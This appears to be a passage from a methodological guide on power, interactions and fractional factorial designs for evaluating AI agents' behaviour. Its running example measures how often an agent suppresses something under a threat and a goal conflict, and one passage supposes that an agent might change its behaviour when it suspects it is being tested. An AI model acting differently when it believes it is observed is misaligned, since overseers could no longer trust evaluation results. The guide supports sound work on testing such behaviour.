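The second row covers factors whose effects multiply. If the threat and the conflict each double the suppression rate from a 10% baseline, the four rates are 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The main effect is then 15 points and the interaction 10, so detecting the interaction takes (2 × 15 ÷ 10)² = 9 times as many runs as detecting the main effect with the same power. The multiple is 4 if each factor triples the rate and 25 if each multiplies it by 1.5. If each factor doubles the rate and there are 40 runs per cell, power is about 65% for the main effect of the threat and about 12% for the interaction.

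Uri Simonsohn reaches different figures on Data Colada because he starts from a different comparison. Researchers often show an effect in a first study with two cells, then run a second study with four cells to show that some other factor removes it. The interaction in the second study is as large as the original effect, but its estimate combines the errors of four cells instead of two, so the second study needs twice as many participants per cell for the same power. It also has twice as many cells, so if the first study had 100 participants, the second needs 400. If the number per cell stays the same, power falls from 80% to 51%.

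If the other factor weakens the effect by 70% instead of removing it, the second study needs four times as many participants per cell as the first, or 800 in total. Showing that a third factor removes the interaction would take 1,600. Simonsohn also says that studies of reversed effects may need only 30% to 50% more participants per cell than the first study. By the same arithmetic, that range applies when the opposite effect is about 15% to 25% as large as the original. A complete reversal would need half as many per cell as the first study.

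Gelman's rule requires no extra runs for an effect that disappears in one setting, while Simonsohn's requires four times as many, because they use different baselines. Suppose the threat has an effect of 40 points with a conflict and none without one. Gelman's baseline is the average effect of 20 points in the four-cell design, and Simonsohn's is the 40-point simple effect in a two-cell design, which is much easier to detect. Both calculations are correct, but Simonsohn's is the relevant one for an evaluator who has already found an effect in a focused design.

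For example, an evaluator might use 40 runs in each of two cells to detect a threat effect of 31 points. Showing with the same power that a statement about human review removes the effect would take 80 runs in each of four cells, or 320 runs in total, which is twice the budget.

Simonsohn's example is a 1988 psychology paper by Fritz Strack and colleagues. In its first study, participants found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth than when they held it with their lips. The second study tested whether the effect was smaller when participants held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. The first study had 31 participants per cell, so the second needed at least 62 per cell, but it had 21. If the first study had 80% power, the second had about 37%. The second study's nonsignificant interaction is therefore weak evidence about whether the timing mattered.

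Testing the two simple effects separately and claiming an interaction if only one is significant is a common shortcut that can produce false positives. Simonsohn suspects that this explains part of the apparent success of small interaction studies. Suppose the threat raises suppression by 31 points both with and without a conflict, so there is no interaction, and each test has 80% power. Exactly one of the two effects will then be significant in 32% of evaluations (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

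### The claim that interactions have equal power

CADIO lists as a misconception the belief that a factorial experiment always has less power for interactions than for main effects. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a brain research unit in Cambridge, makes a similar argument. In its simulation of a four-cell experiment with 40 participants, both main effects and the interaction have the same power, about 35%. This seems to contradict Gelman because the tutorial and Gelman use "the same size" to mean different things.

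Both sources measure effects by the coefficients of a regression model:

rate = *m* + α*x*ₐ + β*x*ᵦ + γ*x*ₐ*x*ᵦ.

Here *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ show whether the threat and the conflict are present. If the evaluator codes absent as −1 and present as +1, adding the threat changes *x*ₐ by 2. The main effect of the threat is therefore 2α, while the interaction is 4γ. With 160 runs and rates near 50%, all three coefficients have a standard error of 4.0 points, so equal coefficients have equal power. But if α and γ are equal, the interaction is twice the main effect.

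The cell rates show what this involves. Take an average rate *m* of 27.5% and set all three coefficients to 7.5 points:

| Cell | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | 27.5 − 7.5 − 7.5 + 7.5 | 20% |
| *a* | 27.5 + 7.5 − 7.5 − 7.5 | 20% |
| *b* | 27.5 − 7.5 + 7.5 − 7.5 | 20% |
| *ab* | 27.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 | 50% |

These are the rates in Truth 2. Coefficients of equal size always make one cell differ from three identical ones. In Gelman's example, the effect is 15 in one setting and 25 in the other, so α is 10 and γ is 2.5. Gelman calls this interaction half the size of the main effect, but on the −1/+1 scale it is a quarter of the size.

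Walwyn and colleagues explain that Yates halved the interaction in his definition partly to give it the same precision as the main effects. In the four-cell design, halving reduces the interaction's standard error from 15.8 to 7.9 points, but it also halves the effect, so power stays the same.

Recoding the factors has no influence on the power of the interaction test either. Gelman simulated 1,000 observations with a standard deviation of 10 under three codings:

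| Coding of absent and present | Standard error of the coefficient for one factor | Standard error of the interaction coefficient | What the coefficient for one factor measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 | main effect |
| 0 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 | simple effect with the other factor absent |
| −1 and +1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | half the main effect |

The last coding has the smallest standard errors only because its coefficients are smaller. The 0/1 coding often causes mistakes because software output may list a simple effect where readers expect a main effect. In a four-cell design, the simple effect's standard error is √2 times that of the main effect, which is why the earlier table shows 11.2 points next to 7.9.

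The remaining disagreement is about how large interactions usually are. The MRC CBU tutorial assumes equal coefficients because researchers often have no reason to expect an interaction to be smaller. However, this assumption amounts to predicting that one cell will differ from the rest. CADIO accepts that interactions may be smaller in practice and will then have less power. Gelman assumes one-half as a starting point and acknowledges that larger interactions occur. An evaluator can avoid the argument by writing down the four rates that each hypothesis predicts and calculating the interaction and its standard error from them.

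### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

Low power also makes significant estimates exaggerate the effect. The 11-point interaction above has a standard error of 15.8 points, so an estimate has to reach 31 points to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 2.8 times the true value. In Gelman's simulation of this case, where the true value is 0.7 standard errors, these estimates average 2.4 standard errors, which would be about 38 points in the example. About 4% of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign, suggesting that a conflict weakens the effect of the threat.

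The exaggeration depends on the power of the test. For estimates that are significant in the right direction, it is on average:

| Power | Average significant estimate, compared with the true effect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 3.5 times |

The same problem affects simple effects in designs with many cells. If a threat truly raises suppression by 30 points in one setting of the sixteen-cell design, a test of that simple effect has about 27% power, and the significant estimates would average about 57 points. An evaluator who tested the eight simple effects of the threat and reported only the significant ones would badly distort the results, even if every effect were real.

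Gelman is most critical of researchers who plan a study around a main effect, fail to find it and then turn to the interactions. With four factors there are 11 interactions to search. Even if none exists, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 43%. The estimates that reach significance are the ones most inflated by noise. Gelman advises researchers to accept that estimates of interactions will be uncertain, and not to expect a significance test to settle them.

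Exaggerated estimates also distort planning. If a small pilot experiment finds a significant 40-point effect, a main experiment designed to detect 40 points will probably be too small.

### Finding power by simulation

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when rates are close to 0% or 100% or when cells are very small. With a true rate of 5%, for instance, 10 runs produce no suppressions 60% of the time, and the estimated standard error for that cell is then zero. Such cells require exact tests. The formula also does not account for runs that share a scenario, the use of logistic regression, or corrections for multiple tests.

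Simulation can handle all of these cases. The evaluator invents data from guessed rates, analyses them and counts how often the analysis finds the effect:

1. Write down a guessed rate and a size for each of the four cells.
2. For each cell, draw a random number of suppressions from a binomial distribution with that rate and size.
3. Analyse these invented counts with the test planned for the real data, and record whether the result is significant.
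4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Change the rates so that the effect is zero and repeat the whole procedure. The share of significant results should now be about 5%.

Suppose the guessed rates are 5%, 10%, 10% and 30%, with 40 runs per cell. The interaction is 15 points, and the formula gives about 30% power. One round of the simulation might draw 3, 3, 4 and 14 suppressions. The observed interaction would be 25 points, with a standard error of 10.7. This estimate is significant but well above the true 15. For step 5, the evaluator could lower the last rate to 15%, which removes the interaction in percentage points. The estimated power has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 rounds and 0.5 with 10,000.

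The guessed rates are the weak part of the method, so less favourable ones are worth trying too. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, did this for an experiment in which people and a language model rewrote statements to fool an automated lie detector. They were testing for an interaction, that is, whether the difference between human and machine attackers depended on whether the original statement was true. They used a pilot study of 386 attacks to simulate 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size. If the interaction was as large as in the pilot, 304 attacks gave 76% power and 456 gave 93%. They then repeated the simulation with smaller interactions, in case the pilot had exaggerated the effect. At half the pilot's estimate, 80% power required 1,216 attacks, and at a quarter,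 no sample size they tried reached 80%.

The simulation should also allow for lost data. Pfründer and colleagues expected to exclude about 10% of their 660 attacks but excluded 24%, leaving 501. AI evaluations lose runs too. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether coding agents followed an instruction to add a comment to every function they wrote. In some runs, one model asked a clarifying question instead of writing code, so there was nothing to score.

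McMillan's study also shows that the simple formula can give a very different power from a more complex analysis. With the study's 50 runs per condition, if each run gave one yes-or-no result and the rates were near 50%, a comparison of two conditions would have only about 17% power to detect a 10-point difference. But some tasks produced 15 or more functions per run, and the analysis scored each function while allowing for differences between runs and tasks. In McMillan's simulations, power to detect a 10-point shift ranged from 70% for the length of the configuration file to 99% for a conflicting instruction. McMillan attributes the 70% to the 3 degrees of freedom in the test for length, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the test for the position of the instruction had 4 degrees of freedom and 99% power.

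Finally, the simulated data in a power analysis must have the same structure as the real experiment. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, averaged two or three repeated calls to the model in each cell before testing for differences. An early version of its power analysis simulated only one call per cell, and correcting this made the power figures roughly twice as favourable. With 12 matched sets of cases and three calls per cell, the tests on lending and medical triage had 92% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The study had found no significant discrimination in those two areas, and the corrected power makes that result real evidence against effects of that size. For a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, power was only 48%.

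## How interactions change what each design reports

Extra runs make an estimate more precise, but they don't change which quantity the design estimates. When factors interact, two designs can therefore produce different estimates of what looks like the same effect, even with unlimited runs.

To see where the answers diverge, let A and B be the main effects of the threat and the conflict in Yates's notation, and let AB be their interaction in his half-sized version. Under Truth 1, A is 30 points, and B and AB are zero. Under Truth 2, all three are 15 points.

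| Comparison | What it estimates | Truth 1 | Truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against no threat, without a conflict: *a* − (1) | A − AB | 30 | 0 |
| Threat against no threat, with a conflict: *ab* − *b* | A + AB | 30 | 30 |
| Both against neither: *ab* − (1) | A + B | 30 | 30 |
| Threat alone against conflict alone: *a* − *b* | A − B | 30 | 0 |

A two-cell design makes only one of these comparisons. If the evaluator leaves out the conflict and finds no effect, the threat may have no effect with or without the conflict, or A and AB may happen to be equal, as in Truth 2. Statisticians call this aliasing. The design estimates only the sum or difference of two effects, so it cannot separate them. When the threat and the conflict always appear in the same prompt, the result is 30 points under both truths (third row).

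Every further factor that the evaluator holds fixed adds more terms. With B, C and D all absent, the two-cell design estimates

A − AB − AC − AD + ABC + ABD + ACD − ABCD.

The two-cell design estimates the simple effect of a threat at one setting without bias, which is enough for an evaluator asking only about that setting. This simple effect equals the main effect only if the seven interaction terms are zero or cancel out, so describing the result as the effect of a threat in general can be misleading.

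### Power under different truths

The next table gives the chance of a significant result from 160 runs. Its last column shows the crossover from the discussion of scales, in which the threat raises suppression from 20% to 40% without a conflict but lowers it from 50% to 30% with one. An agent might behave this way if threat and conflict together made it suspect it was being tested.

| Design and test | Truth 1 | Truth 2 | Crossover |
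|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells, conflict absent | 99% | 5% | 81% |
| Two cells, conflict present | 99% | 99% | 75% |
| Four cells, main effect of the threat | 99% | 60% | 5% |
| Four cells, effect of the threat without a conflict | 84% | 5% | 52% |
| Four cells, effect of the threat with a conflict | 84% | 84% | 46% |
| Four cells, interaction | 5% | 60% | 78% |

Where the table shows 5%, the true effect is zero and any significant result is a false positive.

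Under Truth 1, the four-cell design tests the main effect with the same power as the two-cell comparison, and it also shows whether the conflict matters. Under Truth 2, the two-cell design has more power than any test in the four-cell design if the evaluator includes the conflict, but it detects nothing if the evaluator leaves it out. The four-cell design has intermediate power whichever setting matters. Only about 38% of four-cell evaluations would find both the main effect and the interaction significant, and 18% would find neither.

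Under Truth 2, a two-cell design whose setting is chosen by coin toss would detect the threat's effect in 52% of evaluations, slightly less than the 60% for the main effect. The main effect loses this advantage when the threat's effect depends on more factors. Suppose the threat adds 30 points only if B, C and D are all present, which is one setting out of eight. The sixteen-cell design averages over all eight settings, so its main effect is 30/8, or 3.75 points, and the power to detect it is about 9%. Putting all 160 runs in one of the eight settings, picked at random, would detect the effect more often, but still only about 17% of the time.

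In the crossover, the main effect of the threat is zero, although the threat changes the suppression rate by 20 points in both settings. An evaluator who looked only at main effects would conclude that threats don't matter. The two-cell design would usually find an effect, but the direction of that effect would depend on the setting.

Something similar happened in a trial of text messages to help 1,310 smokers quit, which Walwyn and colleagues reanalysed. Some messages aimed to improve people's capability to stop and others their opportunity. After a month, 41% of those who received neither kind were abstinent, compared with 43% of those who received only one kind and 31% of those who received both. Each kind therefore had a simple effect of +2 percentage points without the other and −12 points with it. The interaction was significant, but the main effects, at −5 points each, were not. A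 two-cell trial of the capability messages would have found them slightly helpful if no one also received the opportunity messages, and clearly harmful if everyone did.

### Long and short models

An evaluator who has run all four cells still has to choose an analysis. Economists distinguish a long model, which includes the interaction, from a short model, which leaves it out. If *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ are 0 when threat and conflict are absent and 1 when they are present, the two models are

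long: rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*ₐ + *b*₂*x*ᵦ + *b*₃*x*ₐ*x*ᵦ

short: rate = *k*₀ + *k*₁*x*ₐ + *k*₂*x*ᵦ

In the long model, *b*₁ is the effect of the threat without a conflict and *b*₃ is the full interaction. In the short model, *k*₁ has to describe the threat with a single number. If the conflict is equally common in runs with and without the threat, that number is

*k*₁ = *b*₁ + *b*₃ × (share of runs with a conflict).

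Under Truth 2, with a conflict in half the runs, *k*₁ is 0 + 30 × ½ = 15 points, although the threat has no effect without a conflict. With a conflict in only a tenth of the runs, *k*₁ would be 3 points for the same agent. The short model's *k*₁ therefore depends partly on how the evaluator divided the runs.

The short model is more precise than the long model. With 40 runs per cell and rates near 50%, its estimate of the threat's effect has a standard error of 7.9 points, compared with 11.2 for *b*₁ in the long model. If there is no interaction, both estimate the same effect, and the long model needs twice as many runs to be as precise. If there is an interaction, *b*₁ estimates the threat's effect without a conflict, while the short model estimates the average of its effects with and without one. Under Truth 2, an evaluator who used the short model to test whether the threat matters without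 a conflict would, about 60% of the time, wrongly conclude that it does.

Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined how often this choice affects published results. They collected 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 of which used the short model. When they reanalysed the data with the interactions included, more than half of the published results were no longer statistically significant.

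Part of that loss would occur even without interactions, because the long model is less precise. Suppose every experiment had four equal cells, every effect was real and no factors interacted. If each short-model test had 80% power, about 39% of the significant results would lose significance in the long model. At 50% power, about 51% would. The reanalysis therefore shows how heavily the published conclusions relied on an assumption of no interaction, but not that the assumption was false. The experiments could rarely show whether the assumption was true, because most had too little power to detect interactions, as Muralidharan and colleagues note in their 2019 working paper.

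Including the interaction doesn't have to make the estimate of the threat's effect less precise. With −½/+½ coding, the long model's coefficient for the threat is the main effect, and Walwyn and colleagues show algebraically that it has the same value and standard error as in the short model when the cells are equal in size. World Bank economist Berk Özler recommends this approach in Development Impact's *(What) Should you do (with) experiments with factorial designs?* for researchers who want an average effect, because it makes clear that the number is an average and shows how much the effect varies.

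The coding can also match the average to a particular deployment. If one in ten deployed agents has a goal conflict, coding the conflict as −0.1 when absent and +0.9 when present makes the threat's coefficient the average effect for that mix. The choice between long and short models therefore depends mainly on which effect the evaluator wants to estimate. Either model can estimate the main effect, but estimating the effect without a conflict from the short model requires assuming that there is no interaction.

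### Testing for the interaction first

A common compromise is to fit the long model, test the interaction and switch to the short model if the interaction is not significant. Özler writes that many respected researchers have done this at least partly. According to Walwyn and colleagues, Green and co-authors proposed such a two-stage procedure in 2002 for medical trials in which large interactions seem unlikely, although Hung had warned in 1993 that it can produce too many false positives.

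The reasoning behind it is partly sound, since the two models agree when the interaction is exactly zero. But a non-significant test does not establish that the interaction is zero. In the four-cell design, the test is non-significant 95% of the time under Truth 1 and about 40% of the time under Truth 2, where the interaction is 30 points. A non-significant result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely under Truth 1 as under Truth 2.

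Suppose Truth 2 holds and the evaluator wants to know whether the threat has an effect without a conflict. The correct answer is no. The evaluator will wrongly find one in about

- 5% of evaluations with the long model,
- 60% with the short model,
- 25% after testing the interaction first.

Nearly all of that 25% comes from evaluations in which the interaction test fails to detect the interaction and the short model then counts half of it as an effect of the threat. The reported p-value does not account for this selection, because it is calculated as if the evaluator had chosen the short model in advance.

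Adding runs doesn't lower the worst-case error rate. When the threat has no effect without a conflict, its main effect is half the interaction and has half the standard error, so both tests have the same power, *p*. If variation is similar in every cell, the tests are also nearly independent. The chance that the main effect is significant but the interaction is not is then *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 25% when *p* is one half. Errors that remain after a significant interaction test add 2 or 3 percentage points. With rates near 50%, the worst case occurs at an interaction of about 31 points with 160 runs and about 15 points with 640 runs.

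For a 2×2 experiment with 20 replicates, *Confidence intervals in regression utilizing prior information* (2007) finds that a supposed 95% interval constructed after such a test can contain the true value as little as 73% of the time. In simulations by Muralidharan and colleagues, described on Development Impact, modest interactions raise the false positive rate from 5% to between 12% and 36%.

The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the main analysis before seeing the data and reporting the other one beside it. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, which supplements the CONSORT and SPIRIT standards for medical trials, recommends this for factorial trials that test two treatments at once. The main analysis pools the cells, as the short model does, and a cell-by-cell comparison serves as a check. Fixing the main analysis in advance removes the hidden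 selection, but the check is weak because, according to the guidance, the cell-by-cell comparison typically has too little power. It will often neither confirm nor contradict the main result.

Some statistical methods also use a belief that the interaction is small without testing it first. *Confidence intervals in regression utilizing prior information* constructs an interval that keeps its 95% coverage whatever the size of the interaction, and Muralidharan and colleagues show that recent econometric methods can give more power than the long model. In the 2019 version, they describe these gains as local, meaning they occur only when the interaction is close to the value the researcher expected. Leaving the combined cell empty also increases power for the simple effects.

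### A prior on the interaction

The short model treats the interaction as exactly zero, while the long model treats every value as equally plausible beforehand. A Bayesian analysis can take a position between these extremes. Before seeing the data, the evaluator states a prior distribution for how large the interaction is likely to be, then combines it with the estimate.

Suppose the evaluator expects the interaction to be around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that it is probably between −20 and +20. With 40 runs per cell and rates near 50%, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 15.8 points. The steps are as follows:

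1. The weight on the data is 10²/(10² + 15.8²), or 0.29. An observed interaction of 20 points shrinks to 5.7.
2. The uncertainty that remains about the interaction is √[1/(1/10² + 1/15.8²)], or 8.5 points. For the half-sized version it is 4.2.
3. The effect of the threat without a conflict is the main effect minus the half-sized interaction. The main effect has an error of 7.9 points, so the combined error is √(7.9² + 4.2²), or about 9.0 points.

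This error lies between 7.9 for the short model and 11.2 for the long one. A prior standard deviation of 5 points would give an error of 8.3, close to the short model's, and a standard deviation of 20 points would give 10.0.

The figure of 9.0 is an average over the interactions that the prior considers plausible. For any particular interaction, the typical error of the simple effect combines random noise with the bias from shrinking the interaction too much:

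| True interaction | Short model | Prior with a standard deviation of 10 | Long model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.9 | 8.2 | 11.2 |
| 10 points | 9.4 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| 20 points | 12.7 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| 30 points | 17.0 | 13.5 | 11.2 |

The prior does very little harm if there is no interaction and protects against moderate ones. It works less well under Truth 2, where the interaction is three prior standard deviations from zero. Even if the observed rates matched the true ones exactly, the analysis would shrink the estimated interaction from 30 points to 8.6. It would put the effect of the threat at 10.7 points without a conflict and 19.3 with one, although the true values are 0 and 30. An evaluator who considers Truth 2 a serious possibility should use a wider prior or the long model.

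Andrew Gelman, who argued for the factor of 16, recommends zero-centred priors in *How does Bayesian inference work when estimating noisy interactions?* (2023). He was replying to a doctoral student who doubted a study of birds' immune function whose models included four-way interactions and had up to 26 or more parameters. He thinks interactions are too important to set to zero but too noisy to estimate without strong priors. These pull every interaction towards zero, so only those with strong evidence stay far from it, whereas weak priors can give large estimates for effects that aren't real. He also warns that no analysis can make up for a design unsuited to the question. In an earlier case, he and colleagues recommended a less ambitious design because the more ambitious one would have given results too noisy to be useful.

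Deborah Mayo, the philosopher of statistics who taught the student, objected in the comments that strong priors don't pull estimates towards zero if the researcher centres them elsewhere. In a behaviour evaluation, an evaluator who believed in Truth 2 could centre the prior on 30 points and report an interaction that came mostly from the prior. A prior centred on zero at least makes it harder to claim an interaction, but it also makes it easier to claim that the threat has an effect without a conflict. Both claims need scrutiny, so the evaluator should show the result under several priors.

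*Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) tested this kind of compromise on simulated samples of 200 and 1,000, with and without a true interaction between two factors, using 500 datasets for each case. When there was no interaction, models that left it out were the most accurate, but some models that included it with a shrinkage prior came close. When there was an interaction, the models with shrinkage priors did best and had the narrowest intervals, with nearly correct coverage.

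When there was no interaction, the priors that did best assumed heredity, meaning that an interaction is likely to be small when the main effects of its factors are small. With the larger sample and a real interaction, the version without heredity did better. Heredity is a reasonable default in many fields, but it fails when there is a crossover interaction. Walwyn and colleagues point out that a strict version would have led researchers to ignore the interaction in the smoking trial, because neither main effect was significant.

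### Is an average over settings worth having?

The choice of prior or model matters less if the evaluator wants the main effect, because all these analyses can estimate it. Statisticians disagree about whether the main effect is worth estimating.

In the 1935 discussion of Yates's paper on factorial experiments, Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want simple effects, that factorial experiments have little power to detect them, and that two-factor interactions are practically undetectable. He described a hypothetical experiment in which the interaction was real but not significant, and the simple effects were quite different from the main effects. A researcher would then recommend a treatment based on an average effect that was wrong for the people who received the treatment.

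Yates replied that nobody had claimed simple and main effects were the same. He thought Neyman exaggerated the importance of the interaction, since researchers identify interactions over a series of experiments, not from a single one. He also argued that Neyman's objection was self-refuting, because only a factorial experiment can show that an interaction exists. In 1937 he added that a researcher who studies one factor and guesses the levels of the others is "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich". This develops Fisher's argument for a wider basis. A two-cell result that holds with C and D absent may fail once someone instructs the agent to act independently, and the two-cell design cannot detect this.

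Medical researchers later used factorial designs for a different purpose, which has added to the confusion. In 1978 Richard Peto promoted them as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one". The ISIS-2 trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers wanted the effect of each drug on its own, which is a simple effect, but used all four groups to estimate it. That works only if the drugs don't interact, and in ISIS-2 their effects on vascular deaths appeared to be additive.

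Walwyn and colleagues conclude that the two traditions only seem to contradict each other. An interaction biases the pooled estimate when the target is a simple effect, but not when it is the main effect. The bias comes from using a contrast that doesn't match the question, not from the design. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* therefore recommends that researchers state whether the effect they are estimating applies with the other factor present or absent.

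That resolves the question of bias but not whether the average is useful. Özler, summarising Muralidharan and colleagues, calls it a strange object that is usually irrelevant to research or policy. In an AI evaluation the average can be especially artificial. The four-cell design gives half of the agents a goal conflict, and no company deploys agents in that proportion. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise average over random combinations of factors, a mix of prompts that nobody would encounter in practice.

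Özler nevertheless defends averages in some cases. In an experiment on contraceptive counselling, the researchers varied both the counselling and the price discount. Because nobody knew the best price, the average effect of counselling across all the prices was as good an estimate as the effect at the existing price, and it used many more observations. *Partial factorial trials* similarly says that averages are useful in medicine when the mix of treatments in the trial resembles routine practice, but that researchers should always check the effect of interactions.

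A fixed setting can be just as artificial as an average. If the evaluator left out the conflict only because that prompt was easy to write, the simple effect applies to that prompt but perhaps to few real deployments. The average is the better summary when the evaluator doesn't know which setting the agent will meet and wants to know whether threats tend to increase suppression. It is the wrong basis for a claim about a particular deployment, especially a claim of safety, because the average effect can be near zero even when the effect in one setting is large.

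With all four cells, a reader can at least replace the artificial equal mix with a realistic one, but the estimate may be less precise. If one deployed agent in ten has a conflict and rates are near 50%, the weighted average has a standard error of 10.1 points, compared with 7.9 for the equal mix, because nine-tenths of the weight falls on half of the runs. The smallest detectable effect for that deployment is therefore about 28 points. An evaluator who knows the mix in advance can get a more precise estimate by running more of the common setting. If the mix is extreme enough, the best design is close to a two-cell experiment in that setting.

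## Designs that run only some of the combinations

An evaluator who can't run every combination can still use more than two cells. They can leave out a single cell, select half of the cells by a rule, or draw a new combination at random for every run. Each option reduces the number of runs needed but hides certain patterns in the results.

### Leaving the combined cell empty

Suppose the evaluator wants to know what the threat does without a conflict and what the conflict does without a threat. The answers are *a* − (1) and *b* − (1), which share the baseline (1) and don't use *ab*. The evaluator can therefore leave *ab* empty and give its runs to the other three cells.

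Both comparisons use the baseline, so it should be the largest cell. If *k* comparisons use it and all rates are similar, the standard errors are smallest when it has √*k* times as many runs as each of the other cells. Two comparisons and 160 runs give 66 runs in (1) and 47 each in *a* and *b*. At rates near 50%, each effect then has a standard error of √[0.25 × (1/66 + 1/47)], or 9.5 points.

| Design and analysis | Standard error for the threat without a conflict | Assumes no interaction |
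|---|---|---|
| Four cells, short model | 7.9 points | yes |
| Three cells, *ab* left empty | 9.5 points | no |
| Four cells, long model | 11.2 points | no |

The long model would need about 220 runs to reach 9.5 points. Under Truth 1, the three-cell design detects the 30-point effect of the threat without a conflict in about 93% of evaluations. The same comparison in the four-cell design detects it in 84%. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the combined cell empty when researchers mainly want the effect of each treatment against business as usual. They call the resulting gain in power "global" because it doesn't depend on the size of the interaction.

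In the ISIS-2 heart attack trial, by contrast, the researchers added a group that received both drugs, although Walwyn and colleagues point out that three groups would have answered the trial's questions. This is the move from the second row of the table to the first.

The main drawback of leaving *ab* empty is that the design cannot detect Truth 2. The three remaining cells all have a rate of 20%, just as they would if neither factor had any effect, so no number of runs in them would reveal the 50% rate in *ab*. Estimating the missing rate by adding the two separate effects to the baseline would also give 20%.

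Such predictions can also fail in real systems. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) examines systems in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search component. The three changes that most improved search individually had a predicted combined gain of 47%, but a pipeline with all three gained only 17%. For how well the retrieved documents supported the answers, the predicted improvement was 28% and the best pipeline achieved 32%. Adding up the separate effects worked for the second measure but not the first, and the separate tests could not have shown in advance which prediction would fail.

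An evaluator who is more worried about agents that face both pressures can instead use *ab* as the shared baseline and leave (1) empty. The comparisons are then *ab* − *b* and *ab* − *a*, which give the effect of each factor when the other is present. Under Truth 2, both effects are 30 points, and each comparison has about 94% power. The design still can't estimate the interaction, because that requires all four cells.

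With more factors, the same approach uses a baseline cell plus one cell for each factor alone. For A, B, C and D, 52 runs in the baseline and 27 in each of the other four cells give a standard error of 11.9 points per effect. This is about half the standard error for the same simple effects in the sixteen-cell design, but only the sixteen-cell design can also estimate main effects.

### A half-fraction of three factors

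A fractional factorial design leaves out cells by a rule that keeps the factors balanced. For A, B and C, a full factorial has eight cells, and the evaluator can choose four of them as follows:

1. Write −1 for absent and +1 for present, and list the four combinations of A and B.
2. In each row, set C to the product of A and B.
3. Divide the 160 runs equally among these four cells, which gives 40 runs each.

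| Cell | A | B | C = A × B | B × C | Example rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 20% |
| *a* | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 20% |
| *b* | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 20% |
| *abc* | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 50% |

Every factor is present in two cells and absent in two, so each comparison uses all 160 runs. But the columns for A and B × C are identical. The rule sets C = A × B, and multiplying both sides by B gives B × C = A × B², which equals A because B² is always 1.

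The threat is therefore aliased with the interaction between the other two factors. The comparison for the threat is

½(*a* + *abc*) − ½(*b* + *c*) = A + BC,

with BC in Yates's half-sized version. In the same way, B is aliased with AC and C with AB.

Suppose, using the example rates, that the suppression rate is 50% when B and C are both present and 20% otherwise, so the threat (A) has no effect. The comparison for the threat still gives ½(20 + 50) − ½(20 + 20), or 15 points. With 40 runs per cell, this false effect would be significant about 60% of the time, and with 400 per cell almost always. The comparisons for B and C also give 15 points, which is correct. The data can't show which factor has no effect, because the same four rates would appear if A and B, or A and C, were the pair that mattered.

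The other four cells, (1), *ab*, *ac* and *bc*, form the complementary half-fraction, which estimates A − BC, here −15 points. Averaging the two halves gives the correct answer of zero, but requires running the full factorial. If the evaluator chose one half by coin toss, the errors would average out over many evaluations, but each estimate would still be off by 15 points.

### Four factors and the resolution of a design

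Aliasing is a milder problem in a half-fraction of four factors. The rule is now D = A × B × C, which selects the eight cells with an even number of factors present, and each cell gets 20 runs. Multiplying out the rule as before shows that A is aliased with the three-way interaction BCD, so no two-way interaction can be mistaken for an effect of the threat. The two-way interactions are aliased with one another: AB with CD, AC with BD and AD with BC.

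Under Truth 2, the comparison for AB gives 15 points in Yates's version, but those points could just as well come from CD. A and B have main effects of 15 points each and C and D have none, so an evaluator who assumes heredity would choose AB. The main effects are weaker evidence in the crossover, where the threat's is zero and the conflict's is only 10 points.

Statisticians summarise these patterns by the resolution of a design. In a half-fraction, the resolution is the number of factors in the product that the rule holds constant. The first rule fixes A × B × C at +1, so it gives a design of resolution III, and the second fixes A × B × C × D, so it gives one of resolution IV. Smaller fractions hold several products constant, and the resolution is the number of factors in the shortest one.

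| Resolution | Half-fraction | Main effects are aliased with | Two-way interactions are aliased with |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 4 of 8 cells | two-way interactions | main effects |
| IV | 8 of 16 cells | three-way interactions | other two-way interactions |
| V | 16 of 32 cells | four-way interactions | three-way interactions |

### What a fraction saves

A fraction puts more runs in each cell, but a main effect still compares 80 runs with 80, so its standard error stays at 7.9 points.

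Chen (2026) proves a general version of this result in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*. With the number of units fixed, the estimated variance of a fraction, averaged over the possible fractions, is the same as that of the full design. For example, a half-fraction gives each cell twice the weight it has in the full design, which multiplies its contribution to the variance by four, and twice as many runs, which divides that contribution by two. Each cell therefore contributes twice as much variance, but there are half as many cells.

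The true variance can be smaller for a fraction than for the full design if the aliased effects differ from one unit to another. In one of Chen's simulations, with 400 units and three factors, it was half as large. But the usual variance estimates were almost the same for both designs, so the confidence intervals would not have been narrower. The gain also applies only to effects on the particular units in the experiment. Evaluators usually treat runs as a sample of what the system might do, and the gain disappears when they estimate the system's underlying rates.

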